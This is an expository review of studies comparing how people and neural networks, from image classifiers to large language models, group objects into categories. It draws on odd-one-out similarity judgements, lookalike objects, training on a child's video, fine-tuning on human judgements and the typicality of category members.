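In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) treated the network VGG-16 as a participant in the odd-one-out task. VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014 that neuroscientists often compare with the brain. The researchers showed it 24,102 pictures, 13 for each THINGS object, and used the last layer before its output to calculate its choices on 20 million triplets.

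They then used the same method to summarise the human choices and the network's. It gives each object a weight of zero or more on each dimension, with most weights close to zero. Objects are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. The method started with 150 dimensions and removed those on which hardly any object had a substantial weight, leaving 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. The 68 human dimensions explained 83% of the variation in people's similarity judgements, or 91% of the noise ceiling.

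The dimensions come without labels, so the researchers took labels for the human dimensions from an earlier study. To label the network's dimensions, they asked 12 people to look at pictures with high and lower weights on each one and suggest up to five labels. Some labels described what things are or what they are for, such as "food" and "technology", while others described how things look, such as "round", "green" and "stringy".

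Two experts then classified every dimension as semantic, visual, mixed, or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, whereas visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16.

The supplement to the paper's 2024 preprint reports the same visual bias in four other networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. Within VGG-16, the bias was strongest in the early layers. The researchers also checked the experts' classifications using word representations learned from text alone. These should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones, and they did, so the difference between people and networks probably doesn't just reflect the experts' opinions. The five networks date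 from 2014 to 2021, so these results don't show that newer ones have an equally strong bias.

### Dimensions that only seem to match

The similarity structures of people and VGG-16 correlated at 0.55. For a few pairs of one human dimension and one network dimension, the correlation reached 0.80.

Several tests suggested that the labels accurately described the network's dimensions. Heat maps showed that each dimension responded to relevant parts of a picture. When the researchers generated pictures to maximize a dimension's value, the results fitted its label. Editing a photograph, for example to turn a white toilet black, mostly changed the dimensions they expected.

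But when Mahner and colleagues compared matching dimensions picture by picture, they found clear differences. Some animals had high weights on people's "animal" dimension but very low weights on the network's, which also gave high weights to things that weren't animals, such as cages and mesh. The network's "string" dimension included objects that weren't like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved. The labels didn't show these differences because they were based on the pictures that best represented each dimension, and two dimensions can match on those pictures but differ on others.

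To test which dimensions affected the choices, the researchers also removed one at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice based on quite different dimensions.

A person and a network might both group a lime with a cucumber and leave out a fire engine, the person because the first two are food and the network because they are green. Given a lime, a strawberry and a green frog, the person would leave out the frog and the network would leave out the strawberry. A single correlation between their choices can hide this difference if most of the test triplets are like the first. Triplets of ordinary photographs often are, because features such as having fur and being an animal usually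 occur together.

### A mug shaped like a cow

Some objects separate features that usually go together. A cow-shaped mug, for example, looks like an animal but is still a mug. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, used nine sets of three pictures, each with an animal, an ordinary object, and another object of that kind that looked like the animal.

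Brain scans of 16 people looking at these pictures showed that a cow mug produced activity more like a cow's than an ordinary mug's in the part of visual cortex that helps us recognise objects. This was true even when the task was to say whether the picture showed a living animal.

Two image classifiers, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, instead grouped the lookalikes with ordinary objects. The researchers compared each similarity structure with two ideal groupings, one that put the lookalikes with objects and one that put them with animals. For VGG-19, the correlation was 0.73 with the first grouping and −0.04 with the second.

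People's own judgements fell in between. When participants arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity, the correlation was 0.66 with the first grouping and 0.41 with the second. So the networks matched people's main grouping but missed the resemblance to animals that people also saw. Later, in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain's electrical activity and found that the response to a lookalike is at first very similar to the response to an animal. Signs that the lookalike is an object appear later and are weaker. Whether a network groups lookalikes as people do therefore depends on whether we compare it with this early response or with a considered judgement.

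*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) examined what would make a network group lookalikes with animals. The study tested AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, along with versions of it that had different training or connections, and CLIP. The table shows how far the lookalikes were from animals and from ordinary objects in each network's output, where 1 is the average distance between any two pictures.

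| Network | Distance to animals | Distance to objects |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet with standard ImageNet training | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Further training with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Further training with lookalikes labelled as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Further training to separate animals from objects, without lookalikes | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Further training to separate faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
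| Training that favours shape over texture | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Training on categories more relevant to daily life | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| Added feedback connections | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and text | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The network grouped lookalikes (objects that resemble animals, such as a cow mug) with animals only after it was trained on lookalikes labelled as animals. CLIP placed them halfway between animals and objects. A captioning program built on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, which is reasonable for something that is partly like both.

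The test pictures weren't in the training set, so the successful network hadn't just memorised its examples. But its training labels, which people had supplied, already contained the grouping. Its success therefore shows that a network can learn this human grouping but doesn't explain how people came to have it. Duyck and colleagues suggest that children may learn it from toy animals, which they often see before real ones. Or the grouping may have evolved because mistaking an object for an animal was less dangerous than missing a predator.

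Even the successful network matched the brain only weakly. Its correlation with the relevant part of visual cortex was 0.18, compared with 0.08 for standard AlexNet. The organisers of a 2024 competition tested a diverse collection of other networks and found that they shared AlexNet's bias towards grouping lookalikes with objects.

### Newer models

Some newer models do better on the odd-one-out task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 500 THINGS triplets, using the most common human choice as the correct answer. The 15 models that only turn pictures into representations scored between 30% and 50%, and CLIP scored highest among them. Ten of the 23 commercial models that take pictures as input and answer in words beat CLIP. These included versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The highest achievable score was about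 86%, because the most common human choice can change when researchers repeat the test.

The seven smaller open models that answer in words did much worse. None scored significantly above 39%, the score for always choosing the first picture.

Athreya and Malladi also tested whether models make errors on the same pictures as people. They used 80 black silhouettes of things such as bears, chairs and trucks, which ten people had already tried to identify. Agreement alone would be misleading, because two observers who are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the pictures by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The score therefore corrects for chance. If these observers agreed on 91% of the pictures, halfway from 82% to 100%, they would score 0.5. Pairs of people scored 0.49 on average.

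Of the 45 models, 34 identified the silhouettes more accurately than people did, but only four of these also reached the human score for making the same errors. All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. A model can therefore outperform people at a task without doing it the way they do. The models that seemed most human on one task often weren't on another, so a high score on silhouettes doesn't guarantee a match on similarity judgements.

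Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which parts of a network's similarity structure are most like people's. They described each of 162 vision networks by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Raters found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% were at least partly semantic. The more widely shared half of each network's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices on average, compared with 37% for the other half.

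Networks therefore seem to share some dimensions that are more humanlike than the rest. But the less widely shared dimensions contributed just as much to each network's similarity structure, which helps explain why the overall match with people can still be modest. Architecture and the amount of training data had no clear effect on how widely shared a network's dimensions were. This fits the idea that networks learn these dimensions from the world, but the researchers note that people built the networks for tasks they find useful. The pictures showed everyday objects, so we don't know whether the result would hold for things that matter less to people.

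Newer networks can also have features that people find harder to understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature and asked them to click where the feature would respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for a network trained on labelled pictures and between 71 and 80 for four more recent general-purpose networks of similar size. The recent networks also matched human judgements less well on broad comparisons, such as between a buffalo, a spider and grass, than on fine visual differences.

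Another problem is that human similarity judgements change with context, as Tversky and Medin argued. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used data from a task in which people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers turned these choices into triplets, with the central picture as context. One triplet showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignored context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. But people had seen these pictures around a deer and left out the canoe, since the other two contain animals.

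Born and colleagues let the central picture change how much weight the model gave to each feature. This improved its predictions of human choices by up to 15% and helped with all three types of network they tested, including versions that an earlier project had fine-tuned on human judgements. A network with fixed similarity scores must give the same answer for the dog, the canoe and the cart whichever picture is in the middle, so it can't match people in every context.

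## Which shared ingredients make a network's categories more human?

If a network must share human biases to match human categories, then making it more like a person in some respect should bring its categories closer to ours. Researchers can test this by changing one ingredient of a network, keeping the others fixed, and measuring whether it matches human judgements or brain activity better. The main ingredients are the architecture, the objective, the data and any human judgements the network learns from. All four count as biases in the wide sense, but only the architecture and the objective do in the narrow sense.

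### Architecture, size and accuracy

Architecture makes little difference to how well a network matches human similarity judgements. *Human alignment of neural network representations* compared networks with different architectures but the same objective, and they scored about the same on the odd-one-out task. The number of adjustable parameters made no difference either. Conwell and colleagues published similar controlled comparisons in 2024, for brains as well as machines. Mahner and colleagues, who studied 162 vision networks mostly from Conwell's collection, cite that work, among others, for the view that data and objective often matter more than architecture.

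Better performance doesn't reliably bring a closer match to humans. Across all the networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and agreement with human odd-one-out choices was only 0.099. Among networks trained on pictures with text, the more accurate ones agreed with people slightly less. Comparisons with the brain give mixed results. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* mentions some work in which more accurate networks predicted brain activity better until the trend levelled off, and other work in which more complex networks matched the brain less well.

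Some evidence favours architecture. *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (Wang and Ponce, 2025) discusses a study suggesting that convolutional networks may reflect how the brain processes images even before training. Architecture might therefore give a network an early advantage that disappears with training. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, transformers at first seemed to match people better than convolutional networks did. The difference vanished among recent designs, because many older convolutional networks benefit less from very large data sets.

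Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the most brain-like dimensions in a network are those that networks with very different designs also learn. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This suggests that the match does not depend on one particular architecture.

### Texture and shape

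In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures whose shape and texture suggested different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly go by shape and call it a cat, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied more on texture. This difference at first looked like a flaw of convolutional architecture.

The same architecture could learn to rely on shape, though. Geirhos and colleagues altered the training pictures so that texture no longer reliably predicted the category, and the networks relied on it less. *Human alignment of neural network representations* lists larger data sets and training on adversarial examples as other remedies. Altering the pictures is a bias in the wide sense, because the engineer has already decided that texture shouldn't matter.

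Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. When an image's shape and texture indicate different categories, a network that relies on both almost equally could appear to ignore shape entirely. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much people and networks relied on each. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on *local* shape, which would mean something like the outline of a cat's ear rather than that of the whole cat. Newer architectures and training methods greatly reduced this dependence.

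Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for medical images rely more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. So networks seem to rely on whichever features are informative in their field. A preference for shape also isn't enough to make a network group things as humans do. When Duyck and colleagues tested a network trained to favour shape, it still placed the cow-shaped mug with ordinary objects.

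### What the network learns to do

The training objective matters more than the architecture. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, differed substantially in their agreement with people when trained with different objectives.

Some of these objectives need no labels. In *contrastive learning*, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. The network learns to represent the two copies alike and different pictures differently. Two networks trained this way (SimCLR and MoCo-v2) matched people better than three others (Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg) whose objectives don't contrast a picture with other pictures. The other three were more accurate on ImageNet.

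None of these five networks learned from human labels, so this effect comes from a bias in the narrow sense. Human decisions still shaped it, because someone chose how to alter the pictures. Changing a picture's colours assumes that colour doesn't affect what something is, which is reasonable for bicycles but would be a poor assumption for a learner that had to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

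Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks that shared an architecture and a set of training pictures but had learned different tasks. The dimensions of networks trained to recognise objects or scenes recurred most often in other networks, while a network trained to remove noise from pictures had the fewest widely shared dimensions. Across all 162 networks, those with more widely shared dimensions tended to predict human choices better (a correlation of 0.76). Learning to recognise objects therefore probably makes a network more human, although this is inferred from two results rather than measured directly. The inference also doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the human categories that serve as its correct answers.

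### Labels, captions and more pictures

Networks match people considerably better when they learn from pictures with text, or from sets of labelled pictures that are much larger and more varied than ImageNet. It is hard to tell which property of the data is responsible, because data sets with captions also tend to be larger, and networks that learn by different methods usually learn from data sets of different sizes.

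Captions don't seem to be essential. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, one network trained on a huge collection of labelled pictures without captions did about as well as the networks trained with captions. Mahner and colleagues compared nine networks trained on the same pictures, some with captions and some without, and found no significant difference in how widely shared their dimensions were.

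Training on more pictures of the same sort is unlikely to make networks match human choices fully. The networks trained on pictures with text used between 400 million and 6.6 billion of them. After the best linear adjustment to fit human choices, all of these networks matched those choices on 60% to 61.5% of triplets, when about 67% was possible.

Training on labels that matter to people isn't enough either. The picture set Ecoset has 565 categories, chosen for being concrete and common in everyday language. Networks trained on it agreed with human similarity judgements less than networks with the same architectures trained on ImageNet, although Ecoset's designers had hoped it would produce networks closer to human vision.

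### Video from a child's head camera

Children learn without millions of labelled photographs, and some developmental psychologists think they start with built-in biases about objects, space and categories. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) tested how far a learner could get without these biases by training networks on video from a camera on a child's head. One child's recordings totalled 194 hours and covered the ages from 6 to 30 months.

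The networks learned without labels. Most were transformers with only two general biases built in: they combine simple features into more complex ones, and they process a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the picture. They even had to learn which parts of a picture are next to each other.

In nine tests of recognising and outlining things, the main network averaged about 70% of the score of the same architecture trained on all of ImageNet. This matched training on a tenth of ImageNet and was far above an untrained network's 19%. Networks trained on video from two other children reached 65% and 67%.

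These tests relied on labelled examples that the researchers supplied after training, so they show that human categories are easy to extract from the network's representations, but not that the network would form the same categories by itself. Better evidence is that pictures of dogs, birds, vehicles, food and other broad categories tended to form separate clusters before anyone supplied a label. This structure was weak or absent in an untrained network. The trained network's mistakes were also often sensible. For example, a search for the pictures most similar to an elephant sometimes returned other mammals.

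The network was more sensitive to backgrounds than one trained on ImageNet, the weakness that makes a classifier mistake snow for a wolf. Orhan and Lake conclude that a built-in bias towards grouping objects by kind may be unnecessary for learning broad categories, but they leave open whether a fully human understanding of objects needs stronger biases. All the video from the three children amounts to only about 40 days of waking life, but the network's training method may be more powerful than anything a brain can use.

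This comes closer to learning without human biases in the wide sense than training on a captioned data set does, but it still isn't free of them, because people shaped what the camera recorded. The child decided where to look, whereas a camera that nobody aimed might have recorded mostly ceiling, and adults had filled the child's home with chairs, cups and toys.

Later work has made more progress on objects than on categories. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard methods still do much worse on children's video than on ImageNet. The paper's network is given one frame of a video and a tenth of a slightly later frame, and learns to predict the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it has to learn what moves together. The researchers can then find an object by shifting one small patch of a picture and checking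 what else the network predicts will move.

Aw and colleagues trained this network on 868 hours of video from 34 children. It outlined objects about as well as several networks trained on human-drawn outlines, but not as well as one trained on a much larger set of human annotations. A version trained on 132 hours of one child's video did about as well on most tasks. So a system with no built-in concept of an object can learn to pick out objects through a training objective and ordinary video. The study didn't test whether the network would sort those objects as people do.

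Adding more human-like biases can still help. *Objects Before Words* (2026) reports small but consistent gains for a network that first tracks separate objects in a child's video and then learns words for them. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), networks recognised objects more robustly when their training imitated an infant's developing vision, for example by moving from grey to colour images and from blurred to sharp ones.

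### Teaching networks with human judgements

The most direct way to give a network human biases is to train it on human judgements of similarity. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) first measured where networks differ from people. They collected odd-one-out choices from 473 people in a data set called Levels, which has three kinds of triplet. Five people judged each triplet.

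- *Coarse* triplets show three broadly different things, such as a lizard, a dog and a cucumber.
- *Fine* triplets show three members of one category, such as three dogs of the same breed.
- *Class-boundary* triplets show two members of one category and one of another.

The table gives the percentage of triplets on which networks made the most common human choice. Guessing would score about 33%.

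| Kind of triplet | Networks before fine-tuning | Networks after fine-tuning | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.09% to 57.38% | 65.70% to 68.56% | 61.92% |
| Fine | 46.04% to 62.92% | 58.93% to 62.92% | 65.92% |
| Class boundary | 70.37% to 93.67% | up to 93.24% | 89.21% |

Before fine-tuning, many networks were already about as good as people at class boundaries, and a classifier called ViT-L scored 93.67%. But ViT-B, a smaller version of the same classifier, scored 36.09% on coarse triplets, barely better than guessing. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

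The classifier's objective can explain this pattern. It rewards the network for separating lizards from dogs and from cucumbers, but hardly affects whether dogs or cucumbers end up closer to lizards. Likewise, the objective hardly affected which classes ended up closer together in the networks that arranged cats, dogs, trucks and ships like points on a compass.

Training with human labels may even have made some of the similarities a network learns less human. DINOv1 and ViT-B have the same type of architecture and both learned from ImageNet, but only ViT-B was trained with labels. DINOv1 scored 62.92% on fine triplets, while ViT-B scored 46.04%. A likely reason is that learning to classify doesn't require a network to distinguish between pictures with the same label.

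To correct the networks' similarities, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a teacher and several students.

1. They fitted a statistical model to the human choices for THINGS, to estimate how likely people were to make each choice. This keeps the information that some triplets are harder to judge than others.
2. As the teacher, they took SigLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. They learned a linear transformation of its representations that brought its choices close to those probabilities. Its agreement with people on THINGS rose from 44.24% to 61.7%, when at most about 67% was possible.
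3. They used the teacher's representations to sort the ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters, and drew ten million triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave probabilities for each triplet. The result is a data set called AligNet.
4. They trained the student networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

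The penalty in the last step guards against a problem the researchers had met before. Most THINGS triplets contain three unrelated objects, so people's choices mainly reflect broad categories. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reported that fitting these choices too closely could make a network less useful for other tasks, and that preserving each picture's neighbours helped.

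Fine-tuning helped most on coarse triplets, where even the weakest student rose to 65.70%. The networks also became less certain about triplets that people took longer to judge. For coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and human response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. After fine-tuning, the networks placed lizards closer to other animals than to plants.

The new similarities also helped the students classify pictures from just one labelled example of each category, improving accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. On one set of pet pictures, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. The students also performed better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. On photographs selected because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

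The correct answers in these tests are human categories. A network that groups things more as people do should be better at identifying what a person meant by a single example, whether or not the human grouping is the best one. So the benefit of human similarities doesn't show that they reflect the structure of the world.

### Scoring above human agreement

On coarse triplets, the fine-tuned networks scored higher than the figure for agreement between people. The two figures measure different things, so the higher score doesn't make the networks more human than a person.

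Suppose five people pick the odd one out from a robin, a bat and a toy duck. Three choose the toy duck, one the bat and one the robin. Muttenthaler and colleagues measure human agreement by comparing each person's choice with the most common choice among the other four. The three who chose the toy duck match it and the other two don't, so agreement is 60%. A network is compared with the most common choice of all five, so it scores 100% if it chooses the toy duck.

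A network can therefore beat the human figure by predicting the crowd better than a typical member does, so the figure isn't a true noise ceiling. The 67% for THINGS is closer to one, because there the models have to match the choices of individual people, who disagree with each other.

A network that predicts the majority's answer also misses the minority's. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgments may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. All their participants were fluent in English, and Nage speakers might well answer differently about the bat.

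### How much came from people?

AligNet is good evidence that biases taken from people can make a network's categories more human. These are biases in the wide sense, since they came from data and the students' architecture didn't change. The teacher, SigLIP, needed surprisingly little change, just a linear transformation. Such a transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the features a network already has, but it can't add information the network failed to extract from the picture. SigLIP must therefore have already had most of the features it needed, and the human judgements mainly changed how much each one counted.

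In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, transformations learned from THINGS also improved the match with two sets of judgements from other people, who had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, so the transformations captured more than the habits of one group of participants.

This fits the idea of a menu of useful abstractions, where the data supply the possible concepts and people supply the weights. It also fits the ugly duckling theorem, under which features alone don't determine which things are alike. The evidence is less clear because SigLIP had learned from captions, so some of its features may also have come from people. Networks trained only on ImageNet also improved after such a transformation, but they still did worse than those trained on pictures with text.

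### Weights that change with the context

The student networks in AligNet still have one fixed set of similarities, whereas people change theirs with the context. For example, people who saw a deer left out the canoe and kept the dog with the horse-drawn cart. Similarities can also change with context in the model that Born and colleagues built.

Changing the weights can produce this choice. Suppose each picture has one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle", and the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (0.8, 1). With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.8 to the dog and 1 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of "animal", the cart's similarity to the dog rises to 1.6 and the canoe becomes the odd one out. The real model learns from human choices how each context picture should change the weights.

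Born and colleagues compared this model with one that learned from the same human choices but had to use the same weights in every context. The flexible model did better. Because both models had the same human data, the improvement came from a bias in the narrow sense, the built-in assumption that similarity depends on context. The network trained as a classifier gained the most. With both AligNet fine-tuning and context, the three types of network reached very similar scores despite quite different original training.

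The model can reweight any direction in its space. People probably adjust their weights somewhat differently, because human attention seems restricted to certain fixed dimensions, as Born and colleagues note.

### Learning to learn

Training on human judgements can make a network more human, but it doesn't explain why people see the similarities they do. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, propose that human representations are organised for learning new tasks quickly. A painter may care about an apple's colour, while a hungry person may care that it's a fruit, so a useful representation has to make many different groupings easy to learn. *Meta-learning* means training a network on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

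The researchers created 7,251 training tasks without using human similarity judgements. They broke the representations of CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, into separate features and made a task from each one. Many of the features corresponded to concepts such as "small animal" or "fabric item". In each task, a second network saw a sequence of 120 pictures and had to predict which ones had the feature. It wasn't told the feature, so it had to work it out from the correct answers for earlier pictures.

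Its first step was a linear transformation of an existing vision network's representations. Demircan and colleagues applied this step alone to four vision networks. For all four, the transformed representations predicted people's choices on THINGS better than the originals did. On Levels, they did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. They also better predicted how people learn a hidden rule, such as whether objects belong in a kitchen, and more closely matched activity in the higher visual areas of three people's brains.

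To test whether learning to learn was responsible, the researchers trained another network on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each one, so it never had to work out which task it was doing. This network matched human behaviour less well than the first in most comparisons. The difference is another effect of a bias in the narrow sense, because both networks had the same pictures and tasks but had to do different things with them.

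The match with human behaviour also depended on the choice of tasks. It was usually worse when the tasks came from simpler features, such as textures and parts of objects, or from CLIP's raw representations, which mix many concepts together. The match with the brain depended much less on the type of task.

The gains in predicting behaviour therefore depended on tasks that might already have contained human concepts, since CLIP had learned from human captions. Knowledge taken from CLIP can't fully explain the gains, because CLIP's own representations also became more human after the same training. But the study can't show whether learning to learn would have the same effect with tasks that weren't derived from human language. Demircan and colleagues suggest using tasks that come from interacting with a physical environment instead, which would better test whether a learner can arrive at our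 categories without being given our concepts.

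## Do language models have human categories?

A language model learns by predicting missing or upcoming words in an enormous amount of text. A learner given only photographs has to work out for itself which animals are birds. In text, people have already done much of this sorting, because they use the word "bird" for robins and penguins but seldom for bats. A model could therefore pick up our categories without our senses, our bodies or anything like a brain.

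If a model can learn human categories from text, then matching them doesn't require shared biases in the narrow sense, although the text is itself a shared bias in the wide sense. Language models can therefore show how much of a category can be learned from words, but not whether a machine would learn our categories from the world alone.

### Clusters of words

Inside a language model, each word has a vector (a list of numbers), and words that occur in similar sentences tend to get similar vectors. "Robin" and "sparrow" both appear near "nest" and "eggs", while "chair" rarely does. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared such vectors with the results of three psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people rated how well items fitted categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. Together, the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

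The researchers took vectors from more than 40 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters. They grouped the vectors using *k-means*, which tries to sort points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to its cluster's centre. They used as many clusters as there were human categories and measured the overlap between the two using *adjusted mutual information*, which averages 0 for random groupings and is 1 for a perfect match.

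Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for vectors of single words and about 0.55 for vectors from each model's best layer, after it had processed the word in a sentence. Larger models had no clear advantage. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, simpler methods from 2013 and 2014 that learn only from which words appear near each other, came close to the best scores of modern models. This is good evidence that the categories come from the text rather than from modern architectures.

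### Robins and penguins

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, which is called *typicality*. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues looked for typicality in the models by measuring the *cosine* of the angle between each item's vector and the vector for the category's name. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a model's vectors are (4, 3) for "bird", (3, 4) for "robin" and (0, 5) for "penguin". The cosine with "bird" is then 0.96 for "robin" and 0.6 for "penguin", so the model's ranking would match people's.

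Most real models did not rank members of a category by typicality the way people do. If people rank five birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, owl, chicken and penguin, and a model's vectors give the order owl, chicken, robin, sparrow, penguin, the rank correlation is 0.2. Most models scored lower than that, and BERT was among the best at 0.38. A model can put all five birds in one cluster and still get their typicality wrong, and the layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality.

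Shani and colleagues think that models compress their categories more than people do. They score a grouping by adding two quantities, and a lower total counts as more efficient. The first is the number of bits the grouping preserves about which item is which. This equals log₂ of the number of items, minus the average of log₂ of the size of each item's group. The second is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. For example, suppose a model's vectors place a robin at 0 on a line, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 5 and a seal at 6.

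| Grouping | Bits | Average squared distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and seal | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; seal | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |

The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep less tidy categories that allow more flexible reasoning.

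But k-means looks for groups with small squared distances, which is the second quantity in the total, so we should expect categories that people formed for other reasons to do worse in this comparison. In the example, "bird" does badly only because the penguin's vector happens to be near the seal's. Efficiency in this sense also seems to matter little to the models' abilities, since it didn't correlate with their scores on a broad test of knowledge.

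The low typicality scores may arise because the vector for "robin" has to help a model predict everything people write about robins, including on Christmas cards, and its closeness to "bird" is only one part of that. A model might still give a sensible answer if asked which of two birds is more typical. Shani and colleagues needed access to internal vectors, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

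### Asking the models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the odd-one-out task. ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and short descriptions of three objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Each model made 4.7 million choices on the same triplets that people had judged.

The researchers summarised each model's choices by 66 dimensions, a number they chose to match an earlier analysis of the human choices, so the equal numbers aren't a finding. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists most of the human dimensions, which include "animal-related", "valuable or precious", "red" and "tubular". Thirty-one of ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension.

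Animals, food and technology appeared in all three sets. Neither model had separate dimensions for colours such as red and black, although Gemini had seen the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 also divided some human dimensions more finely, for example by separating livestock from wild animals and frozen treats from hot drinks. The image classifier VGG-16 differed from people in the opposite direction, by relying too much on how things look. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that the representations of LLaMA3-70B, a text-trained model, predicted many human choices but, like those of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini, diverged from people on visual dimensions.

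Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of people looking at photographs. In one comparison of similarity structures, Gemini's dimensions matched the brain data about 85% as well as the human dimensions did, and ChatGPT-3.5's matched about 60% as well. Separate programs estimated where each photograph fell on each dimension, so the match also depends on those programs.

How researchers test a model can change the result a lot. For Qwen2-VL, a smaller model that accepts images, the similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for similarities calculated from its internal vectors. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. Internal vectors can therefore understate how well a model's answers match people's.

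Models can also estimate some of the statistics that typicality depends on. A feature is *prevalent* in birds if most birds have it, and it has high *cue validity* if most things that have it are birds. Laying eggs is prevalent in birds but has lower cue validity than having feathers, because trout and frogs lay eggs too. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) collected estimates of both from a range of models for 64 statements about categories. Their correlation with human estimates ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for prevalence and from 0.34 to 0.77 for cue validity. Averaging the estimates of several models usually did at least as well as the best single model.

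### What words leave out

People may seldom put a flower's smell and texture into words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 features. Seven features, such as emotional value and size, weren't tied to a particular sense or movement. Six measured how much people experience what the word names through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a given part of the body.

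The table shows on how many features each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Training on images probably helped the models agree with people. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, agreement improved most on the features that people associate with sight, and the strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. From PaLM to Gemini, it accounted for 26%. The newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of images.

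A model that misjudges the smell of a flower may still classify flowers correctly. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do, so people, too, learn some of what they know about colour from language. A model's lack of senses is more likely to cause mistakes in categories that depend on them, such as "crunchy".

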